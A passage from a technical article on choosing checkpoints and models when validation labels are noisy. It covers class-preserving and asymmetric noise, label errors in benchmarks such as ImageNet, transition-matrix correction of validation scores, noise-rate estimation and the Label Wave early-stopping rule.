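Toner and Storkey found one such set among decision trees, which classify an example through a series of questions about its features. They generated 2,000 examples with three classes and 20 features, half of them irrelevant. Pair noise moved 42% of the labels to the next class in a cycle (an appendix gives the rate as 41%). They trained trees of increasing depth (the maximum number of questions). The depth with the highest noisy validation accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 points lower than the best depth's. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on the same data, and its noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

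Under this noise, an example has the correct label 58% of the time, the next class's label 42% of the time, and the third class's label never. Mistaking an example for the next class therefore lowers the chance of matching its noisy label by 16 percentage points, and mistaking it for the third class lowers that chance by 58. At this noise rate, Toner and Storkey's result limits the loss of clean accuracy to about 4.5 points for every point that the best noisy accuracy falls below 58%. A best noisy accuracy of 54% is therefore compatible with a loss of 18 points.

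The effects were the same for the network, so the difference must come from the mistakes that the two kinds of learner made. Toner and Storkey illustrate this with a three-class example in which 60% of the labels are correct, 35% are a second class and 5% are a third. Two models each classify 60% of the examples correctly, but noisy accuracy is 50% for a model that always errs towards the second class and 38% for one that always errs towards the third.

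Their explanation for networks is that each kind of mistake becomes rarest at about the same epoch. They saw this on five classes of CIFAR images and on the three MNIST digits, and proved that noisy and clean accuracy peak together if the pattern holds exactly.

This explanation is incomplete. It does not account for why a network's mistakes rise and fall together, and Toner and Storkey did not track the trees' different mistakes. Sampling error may also have contributed. If the validation set had 300 examples and two trees disagreed on 30% of them, the difference in their noisy accuracy would have a standard error of up to 3.2 points. At 0.16 of a match per mistake, that corresponds to 20 points of clean accuracy. Sampling error affects comparisons between checkpoints of one run less, because they disagree on fewer examples.

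Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, measured the risk of choosing among separately trained models. The candidates were six kinds of learner, all flexible enough to fit noisy training labels almost perfectly. The experiment used 15 small real datasets with artificial noise and five random seeds for each. The table gives the average selection regret in percentage points.

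| Validation with noisy labels | Symmetric noise | Class-dependent noise | Instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out fifth of the data | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Five-fold cross-validation trains each candidate five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time, so every label counts once towards the score. It roughly halved the regret for class-dependent noise, but that regret was still nearly three times as high as for symmetric noise. Choosing at random would have given an average regret of 8.5 points, so noisy validation was still very useful.

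### When the correct label is no longer the most common

For checkpoints of a single network, whether the noise is class-preserving seems to matter more than whether it is symmetric. Toner and Storkey raised the noise rate in steps and compared early stopping on noisy validation labels with early stopping on clean ones. The two methods gave almost the same clean test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise until the noise rate reached 90%, and on MNIST with asymmetric noise up to a noise parameter of 0.33. The results diverged immediately beyond these points, where the noise stops being class-preserving.

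The threshold of 0.33 follows from the structure of the noise. Nine of the ten digits are in groups of three, such as 0, 1 and 2. With noise parameter η, a 0 gets the label "1" with probability η, and a 1 gets the label "0" equally often. A 2 gets each of these two labels with probability η, so it keeps its own label with probability 1 − 2η. At η = 1/3, all three labels are equally common for a 2, and above that its correct label is the rarest. If the ten digits are equally common, 60% of all labels are still correct at this point, so you can't spot the problem from the overall noise rate.

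Suppose the noise in the two-class example passes the threshold, so that 60% of class 1, instead of 40%, is labeled "class 0". A perfect model now has a noisy accuracy of 70%, while a model that always answers "class 0" scores 80%, although its clean accuracy is 50%. Each correct answer on class 1 lowers the expected score, so the checkpoint with the highest noisy accuracy may have learned very little about that class.

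One of Toner and Storkey's results seems to contradict the threshold, but probably only because the stated noise rate is a misprint. They give a rate of 60% for their asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, with all errors in a class going to the same wrong class. This noise is not class-preserving, yet noisy and clean stopping both reached 73.3% with cross-entropy loss. A network could hardly be that accurate if most training examples in every class had the same wrong label.

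The condition also applies to each input separately, and ambiguous inputs can violate it when clear ones do not. Let ρ₀ be the probability that an example of class 0 has the label "class 1", and ρ₁ the probability of the opposite error. Nikolaou shows that a model that fits the noisy labels as well as possible predicts class 1 only where the true probability of class 1 is above

(1/2 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

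This equals 1/2 when the two error rates are the same. In the example of F and G, ρ₀ is 0 and ρ₁ is 0.4, so the threshold rises to 0.83. If a blurred image has a 70% chance of belonging to class 1, it has only a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of being labeled "class 1", so a well-trained model will answer "class 0". This answer also gets the higher expected validation score, because the validation labels have the same noise. The candidate models all tend to learn the same shifted boundary, so comparing them does not reveal the shift.

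### Systematic errors shared by training and validation data

A network can raise its validation score by learning systematic label errors, but not by memorising random ones. If the same annotators labelled the training and validation sets, the network can learn their habits from the training labels and use them to predict the validation labels, including the wrong ones.

Suppose 5% of the photos in a bird collection show ravens at dusk, and annotators label 80% of these birds as crows but label everything else correctly. A model that recognises these ravens matches 20% of their labels, while a model that calls them crows matches 80%. The second model gains 3 points of noisy accuracy and loses 5 points of clean accuracy. Only 4% of all labels are wrong, and most ravens may have the correct label. But the noise is not class-preserving for ravens at dusk, so early stopping on noisy accuracy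 will tend to keep a checkpoint that has learned the annotators' mistake.

*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) cites 2017 experiments by Inouye and colleagues in which ordinary validation was misleading when systematic errors affected only part of the data. The problem is extreme when simple rules, such as keyword searches, produce the labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) studied methods that train on such "weak" labels. With a clean validation set for model selection, all the methods generalised better than the weak labels. When the same rules labelled the validation set, the selected models barely beat the weak labels and did no better than models with random hyperparameters. A model that reproduced the rules exactly, mistakes included, would have matched every validation label, so any improvement on the rules could only lower the score.

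Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, report a reversal in the ranking of two classifiers on small photographs. The training and validation labels both had 40% instance-dependent noise. One classifier was first trained on the images without labels. The other used co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other.

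| | Noisy validation accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained without labels | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

With 5,000 validation images, chance could easily produce a lead of 0.6 points, so the noisy scores are effectively tied. But co-teaching leads by 4.1 points on the clean scores. Symmetric noise at the same rate would have shrunk that lead to 2.3 points, which is still 2.9 points away from the observed noisy result. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, and the structure of the noise probably accounts for much of it.

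### Label errors in well-known test sets

Test sets can contain the same systematic errors as training sets, because the same process often produces both. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged labels that contradicted a model's predictions, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged example sent for review. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

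They then compared 34 trained ImageNet models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full set, but it nearly reversed the ranking on the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th on those images, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had reproduced more of the original errors.

Northcutt and colleagues simulated a dataset with more label errors by randomly removing correctly labelled images, then scored the models on the corrected labels of the rest. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share of originally mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, a small network overtook a larger one when that share rose by 5 percentage points. They concluded that smaller models may be better when a dataset has many label errors.

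That conclusion needs some caution because Northcutt and colleagues did not establish whether the larger models had learned errors from the training labels, had been tuned on validation labels with similar errors, or were more sensitive to the change in labels. How the images were chosen may also have affected the ranking. The algorithm used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet labels, and an image counted as correctable only if most workers agreed with the class it proposed. This favors models that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for code generation, adds that the proposed mechanism applies only to models that have trained on the annotators' mistakes.

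Later work raised the estimated number of errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class.

The effect of label errors on rankings varies. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model could not classify. Nearly a third of its images from ImageNet had no correct label, but scoring models against the new annotations moved no top-ten model by more than two places. An error that no model reproduces lowers every score equally and cannot change a ranking. By Guo's counts, about a fifth of the mislabelled ImageNet images have a wrong label that none of 66 classifiers predicted. At least one classifier predicted the wrong label on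 each of the others.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models much more on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about the objects in an image. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected POPE's labels, which had more errors for one answer than for the other. Some of the models with the best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, then dropped to the bottom of the ranking. This resembles the case of F and G, where the ranking depended on which class the errors affected.

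### Warning signs without clean labels

There are signs of several of these failures in the noisy labels and the models' predictions. The table compares the class frequencies for F and G and gives their noisy accuracy for each recorded class.

| | Share of class 0 | Matches on "class 0" labels | Matches on "class 1" labels | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 70% | | | |
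| Model F | 60% | 77% | 80% | 79% |
| Model G | 44% | 63% | 100% | 81% |

**Class frequencies.** A practitioner who knows that the two classes are about equally common can tell from the 70% that the errors favour class 0. If the class frequencies in a model's predictions move from the known values towards the recorded ones during training, the model is probably learning the errors. This check can't detect pair noise that relabels equally common classes in a cycle, as in the decision-tree experiment, because the frequencies stay the same.

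**One-sided disagreements.** Nikolaou proposes a more direct check, which estimates the transition matrix by comparing the majority prediction of several models with the recorded labels of examples they did not train on. The noise counts as asymmetric if any entry differs by more than 0.1 from a symmetric matrix with the same average error rate. Applied to F alone, the check would estimate that 10% of class 0 and 40% of class 1 have the wrong label. Both rates are 15 points from their average of 25%, so the noise is classed as asymmetric. The check misses errors that the models have learned to reproduce, such as the ravens at dusk, because the predictions then match the wrong labels.

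If about 20% of the labels are wrong and the noise is class-preserving and depends only on the true class, no model can have an expected noisy accuracy above 80%. A model that matches 88% of the labels in a large validation set must have learned to predict some of the errors. This check requires a rough estimate of the noise rate. Ranking the models separately for each annotator or data source also helps, since a lead that appears only on one annotator's labels may come from that person's habits.

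**Criteria that pick different models.** F has the higher overall noisy accuracy, but G is ahead when both recorded classes count equally. The choice between them depends on which mistakes matter most, and the conflict is a reason to examine the noise before trusting either score. A conflict between stopping rules is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. Holding out 10% of the data for noisy validation gave a clean accuracy of 78.0%, while their own rule, which needs no validation set, reached 80.5%. Part of this gap comes from the smaller training set, since holding out 20% lowered the accuracy further, to 77.4%.

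**A peak within sampling error.** You can compare two checkpoints by counting the validation examples where only one matches the recorded label. Suppose that, out of 5,000 examples, epoch 40 alone matches 130 and epoch 25 alone matches 110. Epoch 40 leads by 20 matches, with a standard error of about √(130 + 110), or 15, so chance could easily have produced the lead. This matters little if the two checkpoints make nearly the same predictions, but a lot if one comes from before memorisation and the other from long after it. A clear lead rules out chance, but not a reversal like that of F and G.

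## Correcting the validation score for known kinds of noise

In the two-class example, noisy accuracy ranked model F above the more accurate G because a mistake on one class lowered the score five times as much as a mistake on the other. If the transition matrix T is known, we can calculate clean accuracy from the same noisy labels and rank the models correctly. But T is hard to estimate without clean labels. Some kinds of label errors don't fit a single matrix, though knowing how they arose can still help us design a better score.

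### Recovering clean accuracy

Start by counting the held-out examples in a table N, where N(r,b) is the fraction with recorded class r and predicted class b. The useful table would be J, where J(a,b) is the fraction with true class a and predicted class b, because its diagonal adds up to clean accuracy. If the recorded class depends only on the true class, the examples in each cell of J spread over the recorded classes in the proportions given by row a of T, whatever the model predicted:

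N(r,b) = Σₐ T(a,r) · J(a,b), or N = TᵀJ in matrix form.

Multiplying by the inverse undoes the mixing: J = (Tᵀ)⁻¹N.

For F and G this takes only a division and a subtraction. Class 0 examples are always labeled correctly, so every example recorded as class 1 is truly class 1. These examples make up 60% of class 1, so dividing their row by 0.6 gives the whole class. The other 40% are in the row for recorded class 0, and subtracting them leaves the true class 0.

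| | F predicts 0 | F predicts 1 | G predicts 0 | G predicts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded class 0 | 54% | 16% | 44% | 26% |
| Recorded class 1 | 6% | 24% | 0% | 30% |
| True class 0 (calculated) | 50% | 0% | 44% | 6% |
| True class 1 (calculated) | 10% | 40% | 0% | 50% |

The diagonals of the calculated tables sum to 50 + 40 = 90% for F and 44 + 50 = 94% for G, which are their true accuracies.

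The correction works even when the noise is not class-preserving. When 60% of class 1 had the label "class 0", a model that always answered "class 0" scored higher on the noisy labels than a perfect model. With the right T, the corrected scores were 50% for the model that always answered "class 0" and 100% for the perfect model.

### The cost in precision

Corrected accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, is an average over examples. Ordinary accuracy counts a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, while corrected accuracy counts an example with recorded class r and predicted class b as the entry (r,b) of T⁻¹. For F and G, a match on a "class 1" label counts as 5/3 and a mismatch as −2/3, while "class 0" labels still count as 1 and 0. The wider spread of values adds variance. With 5,000 held-out examples, the standard error of the difference between F and G rises from 0.6 to 0.9 points, so G's lead of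 4 points is still clear. With 500 examples, the standard error is 2.9 points, and chance could easily hide the lead.

The variance grows without limit as T approaches a singular matrix, which has no inverse. With two classes and error rates ρ₀ and ρ₁, every entry of T⁻¹ has the denominator 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. If both rates are 45%, a match counts 5.5 and a mismatch −4.5, so a single label can change the total by 10. At 50%, the two rows of T are identical, and the labels contain no information about the true class. With more classes, T is singular whenever two rows are the same. If half of the crows are labeled "raven" and half of the ravens are labeled "crow", no amount of validation data can show how well a model separates them, even if every robin is labeled correctly.

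### Where the correction comes from

Researchers first used this algebra to train classifiers. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that for two classes a corrected loss has the same expected value on noisy labels as the original loss has on clean ones. For an example recorded as class y, the corrected loss is

For binary labels with known flip rates, the validation loss can be corrected by replacing the loss on each observed label y with [(1 − ρ of the other class) · loss for y − ρ of y · loss for the other class] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the probabilities that a true label of class 0 or 1 is flipped, and their sum must be less than 1. If flips depend only on the true class, the corrected loss equals the clean-label loss in expectation.

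If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, subtracting the corrected loss from 1 gives the entries of T⁻¹. Patrini and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep networks with many classes. Toner and Storkey explain that "backward" correction applies T⁻¹ to the losses, while "forward" correction multiplies the model's predictions by T before comparing them with the noisy labels.

Checkpoint selection is still necessary with a corrected training loss, because a network can memorise the training labels. Toner and Storkey used the true matrix for both corrections on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise. Compared with training to the end, noisy early stopping raised clean accuracy from 54.4% to 70.6% with forward correction and from 42.3% to 59.5% with backward correction. A corrected score on held-out labels avoids the memorisation problem because the network has not trained on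 those labels.

### What a wrong matrix does to the ranking

Natarajan and colleagues also proved that ranking two-class models requires only the difference ρ₁ − ρ₀ rather than the full matrix. If mismatches on "class 1" labels get the weight (1 + ρ₁ − ρ₀)/2 and those on "class 0" labels get (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2, the weighted total is a linear function of the clean error. For F and G the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so F's total is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 16 = 9.0% and G's is 0.3 × 26 = 7.8%. The lower total correctly ranks G first.

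The weights depend only on the difference between the two error rates, so overestimating both rates by 10 points changes the calculated accuracies but not the order of the models. An error in the difference can change the order. The true difference here is 40 points, and G ranks first whenever the estimate is above 25. An estimate of 20 points leaves F in front. Overestimating the difference can also misrank models. With an estimate of 60 points, a rival that gets 35% of class 0 wrong and all of class 1 right would beat F, although its true accuracy is only 82.5%. More validation data won't fix this, because every example is scored with the same wrong weights.

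The correction also fails when errors depend on the individual example. Suppose the collection is half crows and half ravens, and 8% of the ravens have the wrong label because annotators usually labelled ravens at dusk as crows. If T uses this average rate for all ravens, a perfect model gets a corrected score of 100%. A model that has learned to call ravens at dusk crows gets 103%, although its true accuracy is 95%, so the worse model still ranks first, as it did without the correction. An accuracy above 100% is impossible, and so is the entry of −4% in the calculated table for crows that the model took for ravens. Negative entries too large to be sampling error are a sign that T is wrong or that no single T fits.

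### Estimating the matrix from noisy labels

*Dual T* (2020) points out that determining T from noisy data requires some knowledge of the clean labels. If 30% of a group of similar photographs are labelled "crow" and 70% "raven", they may all be ravens, labelled with a 30% error rate, or they may be correctly labelled pictures of both birds, which look alike. Every estimate of T depends on an assumption that rules out one of these explanations.

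The most common assumption is that each class has an anchor point, an example that certainly belongs to it. For a photograph that is certainly a raven, the probabilities of the recorded labels are exactly the raven row of T. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, describe the standard recipe:

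1. Train a model on the noisy data to predict the probability of each recorded class.
2. For each class, find the example with the highest predicted probability of that label.
3. Use the predicted probabilities for that example as the row of T.

The recipe assumes that one matrix applies to all examples, as do most methods of this kind, according to *Beyond Images* (2022). The label "raven" only has to be more common among ravens than among any other species, so the noise doesn't have to be class-preserving.

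Its weakness is that each row depends on the predicted probabilities for a single example, which neural networks often get wrong. If an overconfident network gives its clearest raven a 99% chance of being labelled "raven", the estimated error rate for ravens will be 1%, whatever the true rate is. Even the best possible estimate improves slowly with more data. With n examples, d features and a smoothness of α, its error at a single point shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)). For α = 1 and only ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

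De Juan and colleagues propose estimating each row from a group of examples. They use half of the data to train a classifier that separates the label "raven" from all the others. From the other half, they accept the examples with the highest scores, choosing the cut-off that gives the largest share of "raven" labels while keeping a minimum number of examples. The share of each label among the accepted examples gives the estimated row. The method needs no predicted probabilities, and its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted examples.

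Their guarantee is still loose at ordinary sample sizes. It multiplies the group's impurity by 2 and divides the result by a margin, which is how much more common the label is in its own class than in any other. The margin is 0.6 for the noise in the example of F and G, so an impurity of 2% allows an error of 6.7 points. With 1,000 accepted examples, the sampling term adds 8.6 points at 95% confidence. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a guarantee of about 15 points per entry can't ensure that F and G are ranked correctly.

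Other methods avoid searching for anchor points. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes T-Revision, which starts with the examples that have the highest predicted probabilities and then adjusts the matrix during training. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a model on a subset of examples judged to be clean and uses its predicted probabilities in place of the true classes. This subset probably contains too many easy examples, so the model could be least reliable on ambiguous examples, where many label errors occur.

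The accuracy of estimates of T has mostly been measured on artificial noise, where the true T is known. *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data* (2020) estimated T from noisy labels that indicate only whether two images belong to the same class. At a noise level of 0.6, the relative error was 0.067 on MNIST, 0.114 on CIFAR-10 and 0.106 on CIFAR-100. If this measure sums the errors over all entries, the CIFAR-10 estimate assigns about 6% of each row's probability to the wrong entries. Errors of that size would be just small enough to preserve the order of F and G, even if they affected the two classes in opposite directions. However, human errors often violate the assumption of a single matrix, which this artificial noise satisfies.

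### Estimating only the noise rate

Many training methods need just the noise rate. Co-teaching, for example, uses it to decide how many examples to ignore. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, estimate it by cross-validation. They split the noisy data in half, train a network on one half and measure its noisy accuracy on the other. They assume that a large, fully trained network reproduces the noise, so that it predicts class j for an example of true class i with probability T(i,j). The recorded label is an independent draw from the same row, so the two agree with probability Σⱼ T(i,j)². For symmetric noise at rate ε and c classes, this gives

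noisy accuracy = (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1).

With ten classes, a noisy accuracy of 37.8% therefore implies a noise rate of 40%. Chen, Liao and colleagues tested the formula with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the measured accuracies were close to the predicted values. Some were slightly lower because a network also makes ordinary mistakes. On a harder dataset, these mistakes would raise the estimated noise rate.

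Estimating the noise rate this way requires memorisation, which checkpoint selection tries to avoid. In the MNIST runs with 40% noise, noisy accuracy was about 41% at the final epoch, which the formula converts to a noise rate of 37%. At the best checkpoint it was about 58%, which would give 24%. The estimate also depends on the kind of noise. Pair noise at 40% gives a noisy accuracy of 52%, which the symmetric formula converts to a rate of 29%. Chen, Liao and colleagues used the symmetric formula in all their later experiments, including one with pair noise.

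Another option is to treat the noise rates as hyperparameters and tune them by cross-validation, as Natarajan and colleagues did. But if the score is plain accuracy on noisy labels, tuning favours noise rates that leave the noise uncorrected, because with enough data that score is highest for the model that best fits the noisy labels.

### Images with several true classes

Some datasets do not have exactly one true class and one recorded class per example. An annotator may supply a set of candidate classes, or name only one of several classes that are present. Liu, Perantoni and colleagues (2025) study the second case in *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning in Remote Sensing*. A satellite image can show forest, pasture and a lake, but the dataset records only one of these and marks the others as absent, so all the errors are missing labels.

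The usual score for such tasks is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the images are sorted by the model's score for that class. At each point in the list, precision is the fraction of images so far that contain the class, and recall is the fraction of all images containing the class that have been found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Liu, Perantoni and colleagues select on noisy mAP, which they calculate from the incomplete labels.

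Suppose 100 images contain forest but only 30 have the label. If the recorded class was picked at random, the 30 labelled images are spread through the model's ranking in the same way as the other 70. Recall stays the same at every point and precision falls to 30% of its true value, so noisy average precision is about 30% of the clean figure. In general, losing a fraction β of a class's labels multiplies its average precision by 1 − β.

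Noisy mAP thus gives more weight to classes that lose fewer labels. In the satellite data with random labels, most classes lost between 63% and 73% of their labels, but marine waters lost only 8%, so this one class out of 19 has 14% of the total weight. If a checkpoint gains 2 points on marine waters and loses 1 point on each of four classes with β = 0.7, its clean mAP falls but its noisy mAP rises. Dividing each class's score by 1 − β would restore equal weights, but that requires knowing β for each class.

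The problem is worse when the recorded class is the one that covers most of the image, because a network can learn this pattern and give low forest scores to images with only a little forest. In the extreme case, the network ranks the 30 labelled images at the top of the list and the other 70 at the bottom. Noisy average precision is then close to 100%, while clean average precision is only about 30%.

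Liu, Perantoni and colleagues argue that noisy and clean mAP nevertheless peak at the same time, late in the early-learning phase. In their proof, they treat the class weights as constant and assume that the classes' scores have almost stopped changing relative to one another. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because if all the classes level off together, so does any weighted average of them. The proof doesn't cover runs in which some classes are still improving while others decline, or show that the noisy score can't rise above this peak later, once the network learns the annotators' habit. If it did rise, training to the end and keeping the checkpoint with the highest noisy score would select a bad one, and stopping after a limited patience would be safer.

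Their curves partly support this. With random labels, noisy mAP stayed below clean mAP and followed its trend. With dominant-class labels, the curves showed the expected phases of early learning, transition and fitting the noise. But Liu, Perantoni and colleagues don't report how much clean mAP is lost by choosing the checkpoint at the noisy peak, or give a coefficient for the "strong correlation" they describe between noisy validation and clean test scores.

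They also tested the peak as a signal for when to start correcting missing labels during training. The table gives clean test mAP after 70 epochs.

| Start of label correction | Random labels | Dominant-class labels |
|---|---|---|
| At the noisy peak (about epoch 17) | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Epoch 10 | 65.8% | 57.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| Epoch 30 | 63.2% | 58.6% |

Starting at the noisy peak beat all three fixed starting points. However, the 2.3-point gain over starting about three epochs later is surprisingly large, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs. Measuring mAP on a running average of the network's weights gave a much smoother curve than using the current weights, and so fewer false peaks. This averaging is useful for any noisy score.

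### Selecting on the one class with reliable labels

Sometimes the way a dataset is built makes the labels of one class reliable. Astronomers look for transients, which are short-lived events such as supernovae, by subtracting an older image of the sky from a new one. Most of the spots left over are "bogus" detections, caused by misaligned images or cosmic rays, for example. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a classifier to separate transients from bogus detections without human labels. They inserted artificial supernovae into telescope images and used the 51,550 that the detection software found as examples of transients. They labelled all 43,607 detections from the original images as bogus, although some were real transients.

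Recognising those hidden transients would lower a model's ordinary validation accuracy. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore kept the checkpoint that classified the smallest fraction of artificial supernovae as bogus (the lowest false negative rate on the injected class). The same approach would rank F and G correctly, because every "class 1" label is right and G matches all of them.

But a model that always answered "class 1" would also match them all. Selection on a trusted class ignores false positives, so only the training loss, which still uses both classes, discourages them. The score can also favour a checkpoint that just answers "transient" more often over one that separates the classes better.

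A second limitation is that the injected examples may not represent the real ones. The detection software missed many faint injections, so the trusted class is brighter than the full set of artificial supernovae and contains almost no detections with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 or less. A checkpoint could lose the ability to recognise faint transients, and its score would hardly change. The final evaluation would not reveal this either, because the hand-checked test set excluded measurements with a ratio below 5.

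On that test set, an ordinary network found 88.5% of the supernova-like detections and rejected 92.6% of the bogus ones. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues mislabelled injected supernovae as bogus until these made up 35% of the bogus class, the figures fell to 76.4% and 86.8%. Selecting for sensitivity to transients thus did not prevent a large loss of sensitivity. The researchers did not compare their criterion with other stopping rules, so its effect is unknown.

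A rough estimate of the contamination would make it possible to estimate the false positive rate, by the same reasoning as the matrix correction. Suppose 5% of the survey detections are real transients, a model finds 90% of the injected ones, and it classifies 12% of the survey detections as transients. Real transients account for 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points of that 12%. The other 7.5 points are false positives, so the model misclassifies 7.5 / 95 = 7.9% of the bogus detections. This calculation assumes the model finds real transients as often as injected ones, so faint supernovae would distort it too.

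## Stopping without any held-out labels

Every score so far has needed held-out examples, which the network can't learn from. Holding out more data can lower accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out for validation, but only 77.4% with 30% held out. Some stopping rules avoid this problem by using only the training set. Since training accuracy keeps rising during memorisation, each rule relies on another sign that memorisation has begun.

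### Counting changed predictions

Label Wave, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next. If ŷᵢ(t) is the predicted class of example i after epoch t, the count is

PC(t) = number of training examples i with ŷᵢ(t) ≠ ŷᵢ(t − 1).

Single counts fluctuate, so the method averages the last k of them:

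PC′(t) = [PC(t) + PC(t − 1) + … + PC(t − k + 1)] / k.

Training stops when this average has not reached a new low for a set number of epochs (the patience). The user then restores the checkpoint with the lowest average. The calculation uses the network's predictions on the training images and does not require labels or a noise rate. Here is an invented run with 50,000 training examples and k = 3.

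| Epoch | Changed predictions | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,000 | |
| 3 | 8,100 | |
| 4 | 6,000 | 8,700 |
| 5 | 6,300 | 6,800 |
| 6 | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| 7 | 5,700 | 5,800 |
| 8 | 6,900 | 6,000 |
| 9 | 7,500 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 8,400 | 7,600 |

The average is lowest at epoch 7. With a patience of 3, training ends after epoch 10 and the user keeps the checkpoint from epoch 7. Without averaging, and with a patience of 1, the small rise at epoch 5 would have ended training and left the checkpoint from epoch 4. But averaging also delays the minimum by one epoch, since the count itself was lowest at epoch 6.

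### Why the count falls, rises and falls again

Yuan and colleagues explain the minimum by dividing training into three stages. During early learning, the predictions settle and the count falls along with the test error. Then, in a stage they call "learning confusing patterns", the network starts to fit mislabelled examples. Changing the weights to fit a raven labelled "crow" also disturbs the predictions for other ravens, so the count rises. In their experiment, more than half of the correctly labelled training examples no longer kept a correct prediction for eight epochs in a row during this stage. Finally, the network memorises the labels one by one, and the predictions settle again.

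The rule has to use the first minimum because of this last stage. A network that has memorised almost every label hardly changes its predictions, so the count can fall below its value at the best checkpoint. Training for the full schedule and keeping the checkpoint with the best score could therefore select one of the worst checkpoints of the run, although it is the safest approach with noisy validation.

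The explanation is based on observed curves, and there is no proof that the count and the test error change direction at the same epoch. Anything else that makes the predictions more stable also lowers the count. A smaller step size does this directly, and the basic set-up in these experiments kept it constant.

### How close Label Wave comes to the best checkpoint

The table compares the selected checkpoint with the epoch that had the highest clean test accuracy in the same run. The figures are averages over several runs.

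| Dataset and noise | Best epoch | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 37.5% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 20% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 40% | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 60% | 46.8% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| Clothing1M, natural errors | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| WebVision, natural errors | 57.6% | 57.2% |

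WebVision is a collection of photographs from web searches. The average gap stayed below one point in every setting that Yuan and colleagues report, including other architectures, a text dataset and training methods designed for noisy labels. With heavy instance-dependent noise, even the best checkpoint was poor, so no stopping rule could have selected a good one.

Gaps of a few tenths of a point are too small to interpret. In two settings, Label Wave's reported accuracy is higher than the best epoch's (80.4% against 80.1%, and 80.6% against 80.2%). No checkpoint can be more accurate than the best one in its own run, so either the two averages come from different runs or the figures contain a mistake.

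Yuan and colleagues also compared Label Wave with validation on held-out data, using seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. Label Wave beat the best validation size by 0.2 to 1.4 points in all 14 cases. Part of this lead must come from training on the data that validation holds out. For the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the lead was 1.3 points, while holding out 5% instead of 10% gained about 0.4 points. A simple remedy would be to find the stopping epoch with a validation set and then retrain on all the data for that many epochs, but the comparison omits this. It is also unclear whether the held-out labels were clean, which would make Label Wave's lead more impressive, because the description of the basic set-up mentions noise only in the part used for training.

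### When the count gives no useful minimum

In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues say that Label Wave does not apply when labels have little or no noise. Test error may then keep falling throughout training, and there is no confusing stage to detect. The same can happen when strong regularisation (any technique that discourages memorisation) keeps the network from fitting the wrong labels. They add that early stopping may be unnecessary in these cases.

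That is true, but the user doesn't know which case applies. If the count drifts slowly downwards, a few high values in a row can end training by chance. In experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes on MNIST with clean labels, a patience of 3 typically selected epoch 12 and a patience of 10 selected epoch 37, although the best epoch was around 109. This lost at most about half a point of accuracy, because accuracy on MNIST barely changes after the first few epochs. The loss could be much larger where accuracy rises late, as in Toner and Storkey's runs on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise and in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large networks. Label Wave did work on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, where it came within about half a point of the best epoch.

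### Stopping when training error reaches the noise rate

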